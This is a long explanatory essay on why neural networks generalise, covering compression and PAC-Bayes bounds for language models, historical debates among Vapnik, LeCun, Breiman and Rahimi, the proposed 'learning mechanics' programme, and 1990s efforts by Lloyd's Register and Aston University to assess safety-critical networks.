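An infinite network can be a bad choice even for Bayesians. *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks* compares a finite Bayesian network with an infinite one, which is a Gaussian process, on a task generated by a two-layer network. With d inputs, the Gaussian process generally needs on the order of dˢ examples to learn features of order s, such as products of s inputs. The finite network needs roughly as many examples as it has weights. For 100 inputs and products of three, ignoring constants, that is about a million examples for the Gaussian process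 and about a thousand for a network with ten hidden units. The infinite network does not overfit here, but it needs far too many examples, so Neal can be right about overfitting and still give the wrong advice about network size for some tasks.

### Sudden drops in the learning curve

Physicists already had methods for calculating the typical behaviour of systems with very many parts. They treated a network's weights like the particles in a magnet, the training error like energy, and the randomness of training like temperature. They let the number of weights and the number of examples grow together at a fixed ratio, which they called the load. VC theory usually fixes the class of rules and lets only the number of examples grow.

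The difference matters because test error can fall suddenly as the load increases. An example that needs no physics is a task with 100 yes-or-no inputs, where the correct answer is yes if an odd number of certain inputs are on. The learner does not know which inputs count, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, and any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Each random example therefore rules out about half of the remaining wrong rules. After 90 examples, about 1,000 wrong rules still fit, and a learner that picks at random among the rules that fit is wrong on about 50% of new inputs. After 110 examples, the chance that even one wrong rule still fits is below one in a thousand. Test error thus falls from about 50% to almost zero within 20 examples, while training error stays at zero. The VC dimension of this class is 100, and Vapnik's bound on the error at 110 examples is 129 percentage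 points, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%.

Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, describe three small networks that physicists had analysed in this way. In a committee machine, the output is the majority vote of the hidden units. In a parity machine, each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1, and the network outputs their product. The third network has a single layer, but its output unit switches between yes and no several times as its input increases. In all three, the test error falls gradually as the load grows and then drops abruptly at a critical load. The VC bounds hold for these networks, but they give only a smooth upper limit on the error, so they don't show the sudden drop.

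Martin and Mahoney were responding to a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks fitted even these labels, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that understanding deep learning "requires rethinking generalization". Martin and Mahoney agreed, but thought the ideas needed could come from the physics of the 1980s and 1990s. They model any deep network with two quantities that an engineer can control, temperature and load, which is the amount of informative data relative to the network's capacity. Randomising some labels lowers the load, because if 10% of 50,000 labels are random, only 45,000 examples are informative, while the capacity stays about the same. Stopping training early raises the temperature.

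In this model, a network may fit its training data perfectly both above and below the critical load but generalise well only above it. Adding label noise can push the network below the critical load, and stopping training earlier can sometimes bring it back above. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which early stopping was the only control that made a substantial difference.

Martin and Mahoney's phase diagrams for deep networks are sketches. They did not calculate the critical load of any deep network, and they described their explanation as qualitative. In their model, the test error can also change gradually at high enough temperatures, so a gradual change in an experiment would not refute it. The exact calculations for small networks rely on strong assumptions about the data, and many use the replica method, which mathematicians do not regard as rigorous. The physics shows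 convincingly that sudden transitions can happen, but somebody would have to take measurements on a particular image network to find out whether they explain its behaviour.

### Preferring simple rules without forbidding complex ones

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) makes the strongest claim for the old theory in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, writing that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Unlike Martin and Mahoney, he relies on statistical bounds, but not ones based on the VC dimension, because it penalises a class of rules merely for containing some that fit noise.

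Wilson's main example is a polynomial of order 150, which has enough coefficients to pass through any small data set. Training minimises the error plus a penalty Σ cʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and c is greater than 1. With c = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty for x and 1,024 for x¹⁰. If the data lie on a straight line, the trained polynomial is very nearly a straight line. If the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits the noise exactly. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a restriction, such as the zip-code network's shared weights, that removes the complex rules altogether.

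Wilson also repeats the experiment with altered labels using a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process fits every training label, including the false ones, and its test error rises steadily with the number of false labels. This is good evidence that the behaviour is not peculiar to deep networks. He makes a similar case for double descent, which he traces back at least to a 1989 physics paper. These demonstrations do not establish that a deep network favours the right solutions for its task, so Wilson turns to a bound to argue for that.

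### Paying for a rule in bits

The countable-hypothesis bound applies to any list of rules, even an infinite one, as long as someone gives each rule h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. Let n be the number of independent training examples and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( [log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ] / 2n )

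The proof starts with a single rule chosen in advance, whose true error exceeds its training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Each rule h gets its own allowance t, set so that e^(−2nt²) equals P(h)δ, the rule's share of the total risk δ. Solving for t gives the square root in the bound. The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule exceeds its allowance, including the one that training picks.

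A rule with a high prior probability gets a small allowance no matter how many other rules are on the list, which is how the bound avoids the difficulty with VC theory. The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, though a bad prior makes it weaker.

Wilson uses a prior that favours rules with short descriptions. A trained network is a file on a computer, and if the file can be compressed to K bits, its prior probability is about 2^(−K). The term log 1/P(h) is then about 0.693K, with natural logarithms. For a model compressed to 100,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the allowance is

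√( [69,315 + 3] / 2,000,000 ) ≈ 0.19

so the test error is at most 19 percentage points above the training error. The number of weights does not appear. But a million weights stored at 32 bits each, without compression, would give an allowance of more than 300 points. To bring it down to 5 points, someone would have to compress the model to about 7,200 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") date from the late 1990s and extend this idea from one rule to a probability distribution over rules. The penalty is now the distance between this distribution and the prior. It is low if many settings of the weights do equally well, because nobody has to specify which one to use. The directions with small λ in MacKay's formula have the same effect, since storing the weights coarsely in those directions changes the error little. Wilson notes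 that the evidence corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound. This supplies much of the theoretical connection that MacKay lacked in 1991.

Such bounds can be fairly tight. Wilson reports a guaranteed error of at most 16.6% for an image network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

### Guarantees for language models

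A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first guarantees for such models that were better than random guessing, including for models with more than 800 million weights. The bounds counted each whole document as one example, which left so few examples that only extremely compressed models gave a useful result, and those models wrote ungrammatical text.

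In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted each token as an example. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so they used a version of the bound that allows for this. They rounded each weight in Meta's LLaMA2 models to 2 bits and measured the error on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The table gives the resulting upper limits on how often the model's first choice for the next token is wrong and on the average loss.

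| Model | Guaranteed error of first choice | Guaranteed loss in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 47.5% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 47.85% | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 58.26% | 6.39 |
| Random guessing | 99.99% | 14.97 |

These are real guarantees about models that people used, and nobody could have derived them from the VC dimension. The largest model has the weakest guarantee, although it predicts text best. Under the formula above, its 140 billion bits add about 20 percentage points to the error, while the smallest model's 14 billion bits add about 6. Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern in three sizes of GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI. So Wilson's statement that the newer bounds can become tighter as models grow is true only in some settings.

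The guarantee also covers only new tokens drawn after the passages in the data, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict even after a familiar passage, so a model that had merely memorised the text would do badly. They also estimated the quantity in their bound for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This correlation offers limited support, since any two measures that improve with size will correlate across a few models. Their comparison with simpler predictors is more persuasive. The best guarantee for predictors that only count which tokens follow which was 10.5 bits per token, while GPT-2 with its full context reached 7.6.

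Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models whose training data grow with their size, at about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. They proved a bound on the gap between training and test loss that shrinks when the model's loss varies less from token to token. In a typical case, the bound is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the training loss is around 2. The model then gives the correct token a probability of about one in 7 on the training data, taking a geometric average, but the bound guarantees only about one in 45 on test data. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give one in 50,000.

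Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, whose training data are public, and found that it improved with model size. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because rounding its weights degraded it too much. A second estimate, based on how quickly the loss fell during training, suggests that the information in a model grows only about as fast as the square root of its number of weights. At the sizes they tested, this estimate gave looser bounds than counting bits, but they expected it to start giving tighter ones at 20 to 30 billion weights.

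Researchers have since extended these methods. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade answers and uses a tighter inequality than the earlier work based on compression. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which a program can check whether each answer is correct.

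*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that many standard applications of PAC-Bayes to a model's weights still give no information. It instead bounds the error of the prompts, or instructions, given to a model, but the number of possible prompts is also enormous. If the prior treats all 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 as equally likely, the formula above gives an allowance of about 105 points for 100 examples, so the prior has to favour sensible prompts. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) states more generally that a strong guarantee requires a prior that gives enough probability to rules that perform well.

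### What the bounds do not explain

The bounds give a number only after someone has compressed a trained network and measured its error. They certify that a network which fits its data and compresses well will generalise, but they do not explain why training found such a network. Finzi and colleagues concede that their own argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Breiman wanted to know why networks with very many weights do not overfit, and answering that they are compressible leaves open why they are compressible.

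Wilson's partial answer is that, as a network grows, the weight settings that fit the data and generalise well may come to occupy far more volume than those that fit and generalise badly, so almost any search would find a good one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training error. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ordinarily trained ones. This suggests that backpropagation need not be specially biased towards good solutions, at least in networks small enough for random search. It is still unclear why the volumes are distributed this way, and Wilson calls the stronger tendency of larger models to find compressible solutions "a fascinating open question".

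A different objection is that the models theorists can solve exactly usually leave out how networks learn features from structured data. In Neal's limit with normally distributed weights, the covariance between inputs is fixed before any data arrive, and each hidden unit contributes almost nothing to the output. No unit learns to detect a particular feature, whereas ALVINN's hidden units learned to detect road edges. The neural tangent kernel, a later theory of gradient descent in very wide networks, has the same limitation in its basic form. The hidden units in the physicists' committee machines adapt, but the usual calculations assume random inputs, without the edges, strokes or grammar that a real network might learn.

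Wilson lists this ability, representation learning, first among the things that distinguish neural networks. A Gaussian process with a fixed covariance can fit almost anything, but its measure of similarity does not change with the task. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels. A network trained to estimate the angle can learn to represent them as similar, and Wilson thinks this also allows it to extrapolate to angles far from those in its training data. He adds that other methods can learn a measure of similarity too, and that it is not entirely clear why networks do it so efficiently in problems with many inputs.

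Wilson next considers the range of problems that one kind of network can handle. Geman and colleagues had expected hard tasks to need dedicated machines, but by 2025 engineers were using the same design, the transformer, for text, images and much else. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast numerical series competitively without any change to its weights. Wilson attributes this range to networks and real-world data both being biased towards simple patterns, which is plausible but again doesn't explain where the networks' bias comes from. His concessions bring him closer than his paper's title suggests to Simon and colleagues, who expect a theory that does not yet exist.

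The last item is mode connectivity. If researchers train the same large network twice from different random weights, they can usually find a simple curve between the two sets of trained weights along which the training error stays near zero. The networks along the curve give different answers to new inputs, so they are distinct solutions. The picture of isolated local minima behind Breiman's question is therefore misleading for these networks, and neither the evidence framework nor the compression bounds predicted that.

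## The view that practice and experiment come before theory

Researchers working on VC theory and the average-case theories started from mathematics and looked for networks to which it applied. Many people who built networks preferred to start from the results. They thought that a method that works should be used and measured, and that an explanation can follow.

### A bet at Bell Laboratories

In the early 1990s Vapnik and LeCun had nearby offices at Bell Laboratories, in a department headed by Larry Jackel. In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik put a bet in writing. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks trained with backpropagation work well on large data sets. He defined understanding as having a theory with conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that people would not understand this by then, and added that he would still win if he found the theory himself. Vapnik also bet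 that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later showed the document in a lecture, judged that both men had been wrong. Jackel had some grounds to dispute this, because Bartlett's theorem appeared a year after the bet and included both a condition and a bound. However, the bound was too loose to explain the results of real networks. Jackel probably could not win even in 2026, since the newer compression bounds still do not give the conditions under which training will succeed.

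Vapnik's prediction about 2005 failed because banks and other businesses had kept using networks. In *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab*, LeCun told Piatetsky (2014) that at some point in the late 1990s one of the Bell Laboratories systems was reading 10 to 20% of all cheques in the United States. Vapnik was much closer to being right about researchers. In *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues write that most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, although it was still used in practice, for example to detect credit card fraud.

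### Capacity control or computing power

LeCun and Vapnik also argued about what makes a method good. Vapnik's preferred method, the support vector machine, compares a new input x with stored training examples x₁, x₂, … and adds up the results:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the coefficients α and the constant b. Many coefficients are zero, so the sum uses only some of the examples. A common kernel is K(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between the inputs and s is the width. If the width is small enough, the machine can fit any training set perfectly. It may still generalise, because the width and the number of nonzero coefficients limit its effective capacity. Vapnik worried that neural networks had no equally good way to control capacity.

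LeCun replied that capacity control was secondary to the ability to compute a complicated function with limited computation. For example, suppose a picture of 16 by 16 points contains a vertical stroke, 16 points tall and one point wide, and each point is 1 if it is black and 0 if it is white. Moving the stroke one column to the right changes 32 points, so d² = 32. Erasing the stroke changes only 16, so d² = 16. With s = 4, the kernel gives a similarity of 0.37 between the stroke and its shifted copy, but 0.61 between the stroke and a blank page. A network with shared weights detects the stroke equally well in either column.

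The example is unfair to kernels in one respect, because a designer can choose a better measure of similarity. Patrice Simard, in the same department, developed one called tangent distance, which ignores small shifts and distortions. But a person still has to work out in advance which changes don't matter. LeCun had only a moderate interest in kernel methods, which he once called "glorified template matching", because he wanted the machine to learn its own features.

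Vapnik kept his view after deep networks succeeded. According to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015), he acknowledged that they performed impressively on practical problems but thought deep learning and big data resembled brute force. He told an audience that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not, and that in his own career the devil had always appeared as brute force.

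### Fewer theorems, more inquiry

Leo Breiman, who began as a probability theorist, argued for experiment within statistics, a field he called "plagued with theory". In the 1995 essay that contains his four questions, he defined theory as a mathematical framework, theorems and proofs. He thought statisticians valued it partly out of envy of the real sciences, and his list of theory that had proved useful was short. He wanted "far fewer theorems" and much more scientific inquiry, by which he meant sensible efforts to understand what is going on. This included simulations, comparisons of methods, simplified analogies and the rare theorem that helped.

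A year earlier, in a published discussion of Cheng and Titterington's review introducing networks to statisticians, Breiman had described the people who used networks for prediction as young computer scientists, engineers and physical scientists. They worked on problems such as speech and handwriting, often with 10,000 to 10 million examples. Statisticians asked each other "what's your data model?", while these people asked "what's your accuracy?" They had no loyalty to networks and switched to decision trees or nearest neighbours when those gave fewer errors. Breiman admired this, but he also noticed that they did little systematic research into when one method works better than another, so measuring accuracy did not by itself lead to the kind of inquiry he asked for.

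Two other contributors to the discussion, Bienenstock and Geman, doubted that the practical results were as good as people said. Both had worked on the 1992 bias and variance paper. In *Comment*, they wrote that after about ten years of intense activity the number of concrete industrial applications was "still rather limited". They thought that many so-called applications were only demonstrations and that a specialised solution often did better, citing NETtalk, a well-known network for speech synthesis. They considered handwritten digits a special case, because digits are simple shapes and the training sets were large, and even there nearest-neighbour methods usually did about as well as networks.

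Bienenstock and Geman's remark about industry was probably right in 1994, but it soon went out of date because Bell Laboratories' cheque readers went into commercial use in the middle of the decade. The two also held to their 1992 view that hard perception problems needed better modelling, and thought that learning to recognise objects regardless of lighting, shape and viewpoint was "nearly impossible with realistic training sets". The ImageNet result of 2012 counts against this, although the winning network did contain one piece of modelling, its shared weights.

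Breiman (2001) returned to the subject and criticized his own profession. He estimated that only 2% of statisticians used methods that treat the process behind the data as unknown, such as decision trees and neural nets. The others assumed a model of how the data arose, which he said had led to "irrelevant theory and questionable scientific conclusions". *Remembering Leo Breiman* recounts that the statistician Bradley Efron replied that the point of science is to open up black boxes. This objection is serious for anyone who cares only about predictive accuracy, but it is weaker against Breiman's 1995 essay, because he wanted people to find out why networks work and disagreed only about how to find out.

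### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

The argument resumed in 2017, when Ali Rahimi received the Test of Time award at NIPS, the conference for which Breiman had refereed. In his talk, Rahimi compared current machine learning to alchemy. His complaint, as LeCun summarised it, was that people lacked a theoretical understanding of many of the methods they used, particularly in deep learning. This matters in practice because without an explanation of why a method works, people cannot tell in advance where it will fail. Pomerleau was in that position before his van encountered a ditch on the wrong side.

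LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good and said he was helping to organise a workshop on deep learning theory. But he considered inventing new methods another important goal, and argued that engineering had almost always come before theory. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics. He said this was because theorists are drawn to simple phenomena and will not take on a complicated one until it has practical importance.

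Some of LeCun's examples are weaker than others. Radio preceded information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his equations before anyone produced them. Alan Turing similarly described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, before anyone had built one. LeCun's list also covers only inventions that worked and were later explained by a theory, which leaves out practices that never were, such as alchemists' attempts to make gold. The examples are enough to show that a missing theory is no reason to reject a method that works, which is all that LeCun needed against Rahimi, but they do not show that a theory will arrive.

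LeCun also argued that Rahimi's attitude had already done damage. He said researchers had dropped neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods that came with proofs, because network training was not guaranteed to converge, even though networks worked well in many situations. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. He later told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, that it is "completely wrong methodologically" to dismiss a better method because your theory does not apply to it.

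LeCun also told Mitchell about a paper that he and his colleagues submitted to a computer vision conference in 2011. Their network labelled every point of a picture with the kind of object it belonged to. He said its accuracy was state of the art and it was fifty times faster than its best competitor. All three reviews were very negative, and one reviewer asked why anyone would have a network learn features that a programmer could build in. A machine learning conference then accepted the paper. This shows prejudice against networks, but LeCun blamed the reviews mostly on unfamiliarity with the method, so they are poor evidence that reviewers were demanding theory.

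Another of LeCun's recollections gives some support to Rahimi. When LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were reviving interest in deep networks, they believed that each layer had to learn something useful on its own before backpropagation could train the whole network. This turned out to be unnecessary with a different kind of hidden unit, proper normalisation and a few other tricks. The leading experts had been wrong for years about what their own method required. Experiments corrected them, as LeCun would expect, but a good theory might have done so sooner.

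### A mechanics of learning

By 2026 the experimental view had become a programme for building theory. Simon and colleagues propose a science called learning mechanics, which would describe how a network changes during training, as physics describes moving bodies. They value accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, and want every major result checked by experiment. They give five lines of evidence for their forecast of such a science: cases that can be solved exactly, simplifying limits, simple empirical laws, theories of the settings that control training, and behaviour common to many networks.

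Deep linear networks are one of the solvable settings. Their units add up weighted inputs without passing the sum through a curve. In the smallest case, two weights a and b in a row turn the input x into the output abx. Suppose that the correct answer is sx and the average of x² is 1. The average error, halved for convenience, is then

E = ½(s − ab)²

If both weights start at the same small value and the steps are small, they stay equal, and their product p = ab grows at the rate

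dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size η. Growth is slow at first because p is small, then fast, then slow again as p approaches s. The product reaches half its final value at

t = ln(s/p₀ − 1)/(2s)

where p₀ is its starting value. With p₀ = 0.001, this time is about 1.0 for s = 4, 3.5 for s = 1, and 11 for s = 0.25.

A larger linear network can learn many such patterns at once, and if the starting weights are suitably small, each follows approximately its own curve. The network then learns strong patterns well before weak ones, and its training error can fall in steps separated by long flat stretches. This gives a precise reason why early stopping can help, since the weak patterns not yet learned may be mostly noise. A long flat stretch also need not mean that training is stuck in a local minimum. However, a linear network can only compute a linear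 rule, no matter how deep it is.

One limit that simplifies the mathematics is infinite width, where Simon and colleagues distinguish lazy from rich learning. Suppose a network has H hidden units whose responses are of size about 1. If each output weight is about 1/√H, the network can change its output by 1 when every unit changes its response by only about 1/√H in the helpful direction, because H × 1/√H × 1/√H = 1. With 10,000 units, that is a change of 0.01, so no unit learns a new feature. This is lazy learning, and in the limit it gives the neural tangent kernel. If the output weights are about 1/H instead, each response has to change by about 1, and the units learn features. This is rich learning, and physicists call its limit the mean-field limit. An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features, though the equations are harder to solve than in the lazy case.

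The edge of stability is an example of a simple empirical law. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, one step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, which is 200 when η = 0.01, each step overshoots by more than the last. Experimenters found that when every step uses the whole training set, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, while the training error continues to fall over longer periods. This is surprising because one might expect successful training to stay well below the limit. So the step size influences which part of the landscape training ends up in, as well as how fast it gets there. Neural scaling laws, another example, describe how test loss falls as networks, data and computation grow. Engineers already use them to decide how to use a computing budget.

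Work on hyperparameters, the settings such as step size that an engineer chooses before training, has also produced a useful method. The best step size usually changes with the width of the network, so engineers would have to search for it again at each size, which takes a great deal of computation for the largest networks. A method called μP rescales the starting weights and step sizes so that the best setting stays about the same as the width changes. With Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, a network 16 times as wide uses a step size one sixteenth as large in its hidden layers. An engineer can then tune a small network and transfer the settings to a large one.

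The universal phenomena include similar internal representations in networks designed and trained separately. For instance, many kinds of image networks learn to detect edges in their first layers. If the same features appear across many designs, a theory may be able to explain them from the data and the general training method, without treating every network as a new case.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, that theory plays little part in this daily work, and that the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were one or two decades ago. But they do not think this makes a theory impossible. Researchers can record every weight, response and error during training, and they know the exact rule by which the weights change. Few sciences have such access to what they study, even though networks are often called black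 boxes. Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle is complexity, because the weights interact in complicated ways and nobody has found a simple description of real data. They propose leaving out detail, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. Like LeCun, they cite the steam engine and the aeroplane as inventions that came before their theories.

### Has the programme lowered its ambitions?

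In April 2026 a critic argued online that learning mechanics had reduced its ambitions so far that it was no longer interesting. The critic did not expect classical learning theory to succeed either, but still wanted more investment in theory. In the critic's view, a theory that claims to explain much of deep learning should contain a clearly new idea, comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, or very interesting experimental results.

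The critic compared deep learning with solar physics before the Second World War, when physicists knew what the sun was made of, where its energy came from, and how the mass, brightness and temperature of stars are related. Scaling laws resemble the last of these, since they relate measurable quantities without explaining them. Deep learning has only the most rudimentary counterparts to the other two, because nobody can say in any detail how gradient descent produces a capable system. This describes the gap fairly, and Simon and colleagues' own account of the field does not contradict it. But the gap does not make the programme uninteresting, since μP already saves engineers expensive hyperparameter searches and the mean-field limit repairs a known fault in the earlier theory of wide networks.

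A researcher who works on mean-field theory made a similar point in reply. Small networks can learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. According to this researcher, mean-field theory reproduces the method that trained networks use for this task, while the neural tangent kernel does not. Some of the supporting work was unpublished, so outsiders could not yet check it. Within days, the critic talked to the researcher and read more of the papers that Simon and colleagues cite. The critic then admitted to having perhaps been too harsh and became slightly more optimistic, mainly about mean-field theory.

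## The view that a network needs assurance as well as accuracy

The kind of science Simon and colleagues want would predict how networks behave on average. A safety assessor has to decide whether one particular network may control one particular machine, and a good average does little to settle that. If a network steers correctly on 99.9% of test pictures, the assessor still wants to know how it steers on the rest, and whether those pictures are scattered or all show the same bend. An average also gives an error on an empty road the same weight as one beside a ditch.

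The assessor needs assurance, meaning evidence and argument that give good reason to believe the system is safe enough for its intended use. For ordinary software, this evidence comes partly from tests and partly from examining how engineers specified, designed and wrote the program. Several British groups tried to gather both kinds of evidence for networks in the 1990s and found that the second kind was largely missing.

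### No specification to check against

The difficulty starts with how a network is developed. Nabney, Paven and colleagues illustrate this in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (1997) with a computer model of a marine engine. A conventional engineer works out the physics, derives equations and writes a program to solve them, and could in principle do so without having an engine. A network developer collects measurements from a real engine and trains a network to reproduce them, and only the network's weights are specific to the task.

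Nabney and colleagues compare the training program to a compiler and the weights to the machine code it produces. An assessor can check the training program in the usual way, and it is shorter than most compilers. But a compiler starts from source code that people can read and compare with a specification, while the training program starts from a table of measurements. The data have become part of the program, and there are few objective tests of whether data are good enough.

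Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, saw the lack of a specification as a central problem. They wanted a "rigid" one, meaning "not open to misinterpretation". People tend to use networks for tasks that nobody can define so exactly, such as reading zip codes, where no one can write down which arrangements of ink count as a seven. Morgan and Austin also noted that engineers normally handle a complex design by dividing it into components, and that a network is difficult to divide into useful parts. They expected existing verification methods to fail and thought that more complete testing might have to replace them.

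Proving that a network meets a rigid specification turned out to be harder than they had hoped, as the first successful provers showed two decades later. It had seemed likely to be relatively easy once such a specification existed, because a network is a much simpler object than most software.

Johnson, Hallam and Picton (1990), in *Safety critical neural computing*, had worried more about what happens when networks are used. A network cannot explain its output to the person who has to act on it, so that person must often "take it or leave it". It also cannot detect when it is working outside its range of competence, for example after the system it models has jumped abruptly from one state to another. They proposed combining networks with knowledge-based systems, which reason with rules written by people and can show which rules they used. This helps where experts can state the rules, but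 those are the tasks where a network is least needed. They also claimed that conventional networks cannot contain prior knowledge, which was too strong even then, because the shared weights of the zip-code network encoded such knowledge.

### The Lloyd's Register project

Lloyd's Register had been certifying ships since 1760 and by the 1990s also assessed software. Its staff expected neural networks to appear in safety-related products within a few years and saw an advantage in being the first to offer to assess them. They also saw a risk of liability if a system they certified then failed. Lloyd's Register therefore commissioned a three-year project from Aston University. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), a master's thesis from the project's first year, states that there was "currently no established method" for validating and verifying systems that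 contain networks.

Paven's task was to write guidelines for assessors who knew software but not networks. The guidelines stayed confidential for commercial reasons, but Nabney and colleagues describe their principles. An assessor should check both that the developers worked in a controlled and planned way and that the finished network passed its tests and meets its specification, since neither check is sufficient alone. Some of the detailed advice has no counterpart in ordinary software. Developers should keep the training data under the same control as other project documents, and record the random numbers used to set the initial weights so that someone else can repeat the training and get the same network. They should list every assumption, such as the kind of noise in the measurements, with the test that supports it. They should also train simple models for comparison, and watch for novel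 inputs once the system is in use.

The team tried the guidelines on two real projects. The first was Questar, a product of Oxford University and Oxford Instruments that helps doctors detect sleep disorders. Doctors had been classifying recordings of a sleeper's brain activity by hand in 30-second stretches, which took about an hour for each night's recording. Questar gives a score for every second and processes a night in 10 seconds. According to Paven, its main network has 10 inputs, 6 hidden units and 3 outputs, which makes 78 weights, not counting thresholds. A second network handles recordings disturbed by muscle activity, and a third chooses between the two.

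The assessors found no grave mistakes and praised the testing, which included trials in clinics and a comparison with 7,200 hand-classified samples. But the specification contained no numerical target for accuracy, and the developers set one only at the end. They had not tested whether different makes of recorder give different signals. They knew that Questar tended to classify unfamiliar recordings as wakefulness, but the product had no way to detect such recordings. The network's error bars, which show how uncertain each answer is, were unreliable on new data.

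Paven also thought that the developers should have treated Questar as safety-critical. People with sleep disorders are often drowsy in the daytime, and some of them drive. The training data came only from healthy young women, because the developers believed that age, sex and health do not alter the relevant features of the signal. Paven praised this as a sensible use of prior knowledge. A stricter assessor might have asked for evidence for that belief, since most of the product's users would be people who sleep badly.

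The two published accounts differ on which kind of network the assessors examined. Nabney and colleagues write that Questar used radial basis function networks, whose hidden units respond to inputs near a stored point. Paven writes that the developers tried these but found them too slow, and that the final version contained only ordinary networks. This disagreement shows why the guidelines emphasized documentation so heavily.

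The second case was a prototype for car engines. Engine controllers look up the ignition timing in tables that engineers fill in by laborious experiments, and interpolate between the entries. Aston University and the French company SAGEM wanted a network to replace the interpolation. Here too the assessors found vague performance requirements. The developers had also assumed, without checking, that the noise had the same normal distribution everywhere.

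Nabney and colleagues concluded from the two cases that assessors could validate and verify a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. The evidence is thin, because one case was a diagnostic aid with a doctor in charge and the other was a prototype from the university that had written the guidelines. The comparison is also less favorable to networks than it seems, because Nabney and colleagues add that much conventional software is poorly specified and documented. The cases do show that an outsider with a checklist can find real faults in a network project, even one run by leading developers. Most of these faults had little to do with the size of the network, since Questar's was tiny.

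Four problems remained open. Several of the rules of good practice had no quantitative test, so an assessor could only confirm that developers had followed accepted practice. There were hardly any useful tests of data quality. Nobody had worked out how a network could meet a safety integrity level, which is a required limit on the probability of failure. The guidelines also did not cover networks that control a machine directly. Such a network's output changes its next input. For example, a small steering error moves the van and changes the picture, so errors can build up even if each answer looks acceptable on its own.

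### A calculated failure rate

In the project's second year, Fischer's *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (1997) took up the safety integrity levels. Lloyd's Register expected a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that an installation is and will remain acceptably safe. The safety case had to identify the hazards and estimate how likely each was. Fischer thought networks had an advantage here because they can supply probabilities, and he developed a calculation that Paven had proposed.

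Suppose that a network predicts an engine's speed, and that the engine is in danger above 1.6 units. For one input the network predicts 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its error bars extend two standard deviations either way, from 0.6 to 1.4. They lie entirely in the safe range, so the system raises no alarm. If the errors have a normal distribution, the true speed still exceeds 1.6 with a probability of 0.13%, because 1.6 is three standard deviations above the prediction. This is the probability of an undetected failure for that input. Averaging it over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives a failure rate for the whole network:

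failure rate = ∫∫ p(t | x) p(x) dt dx

Here p(x) is the density of inputs x in use, p(t | x) is the network's distribution for the true value t, and the integral covers only the dangerous values that the error bars miss. A computer can estimate the integral by drawing inputs and values at random.

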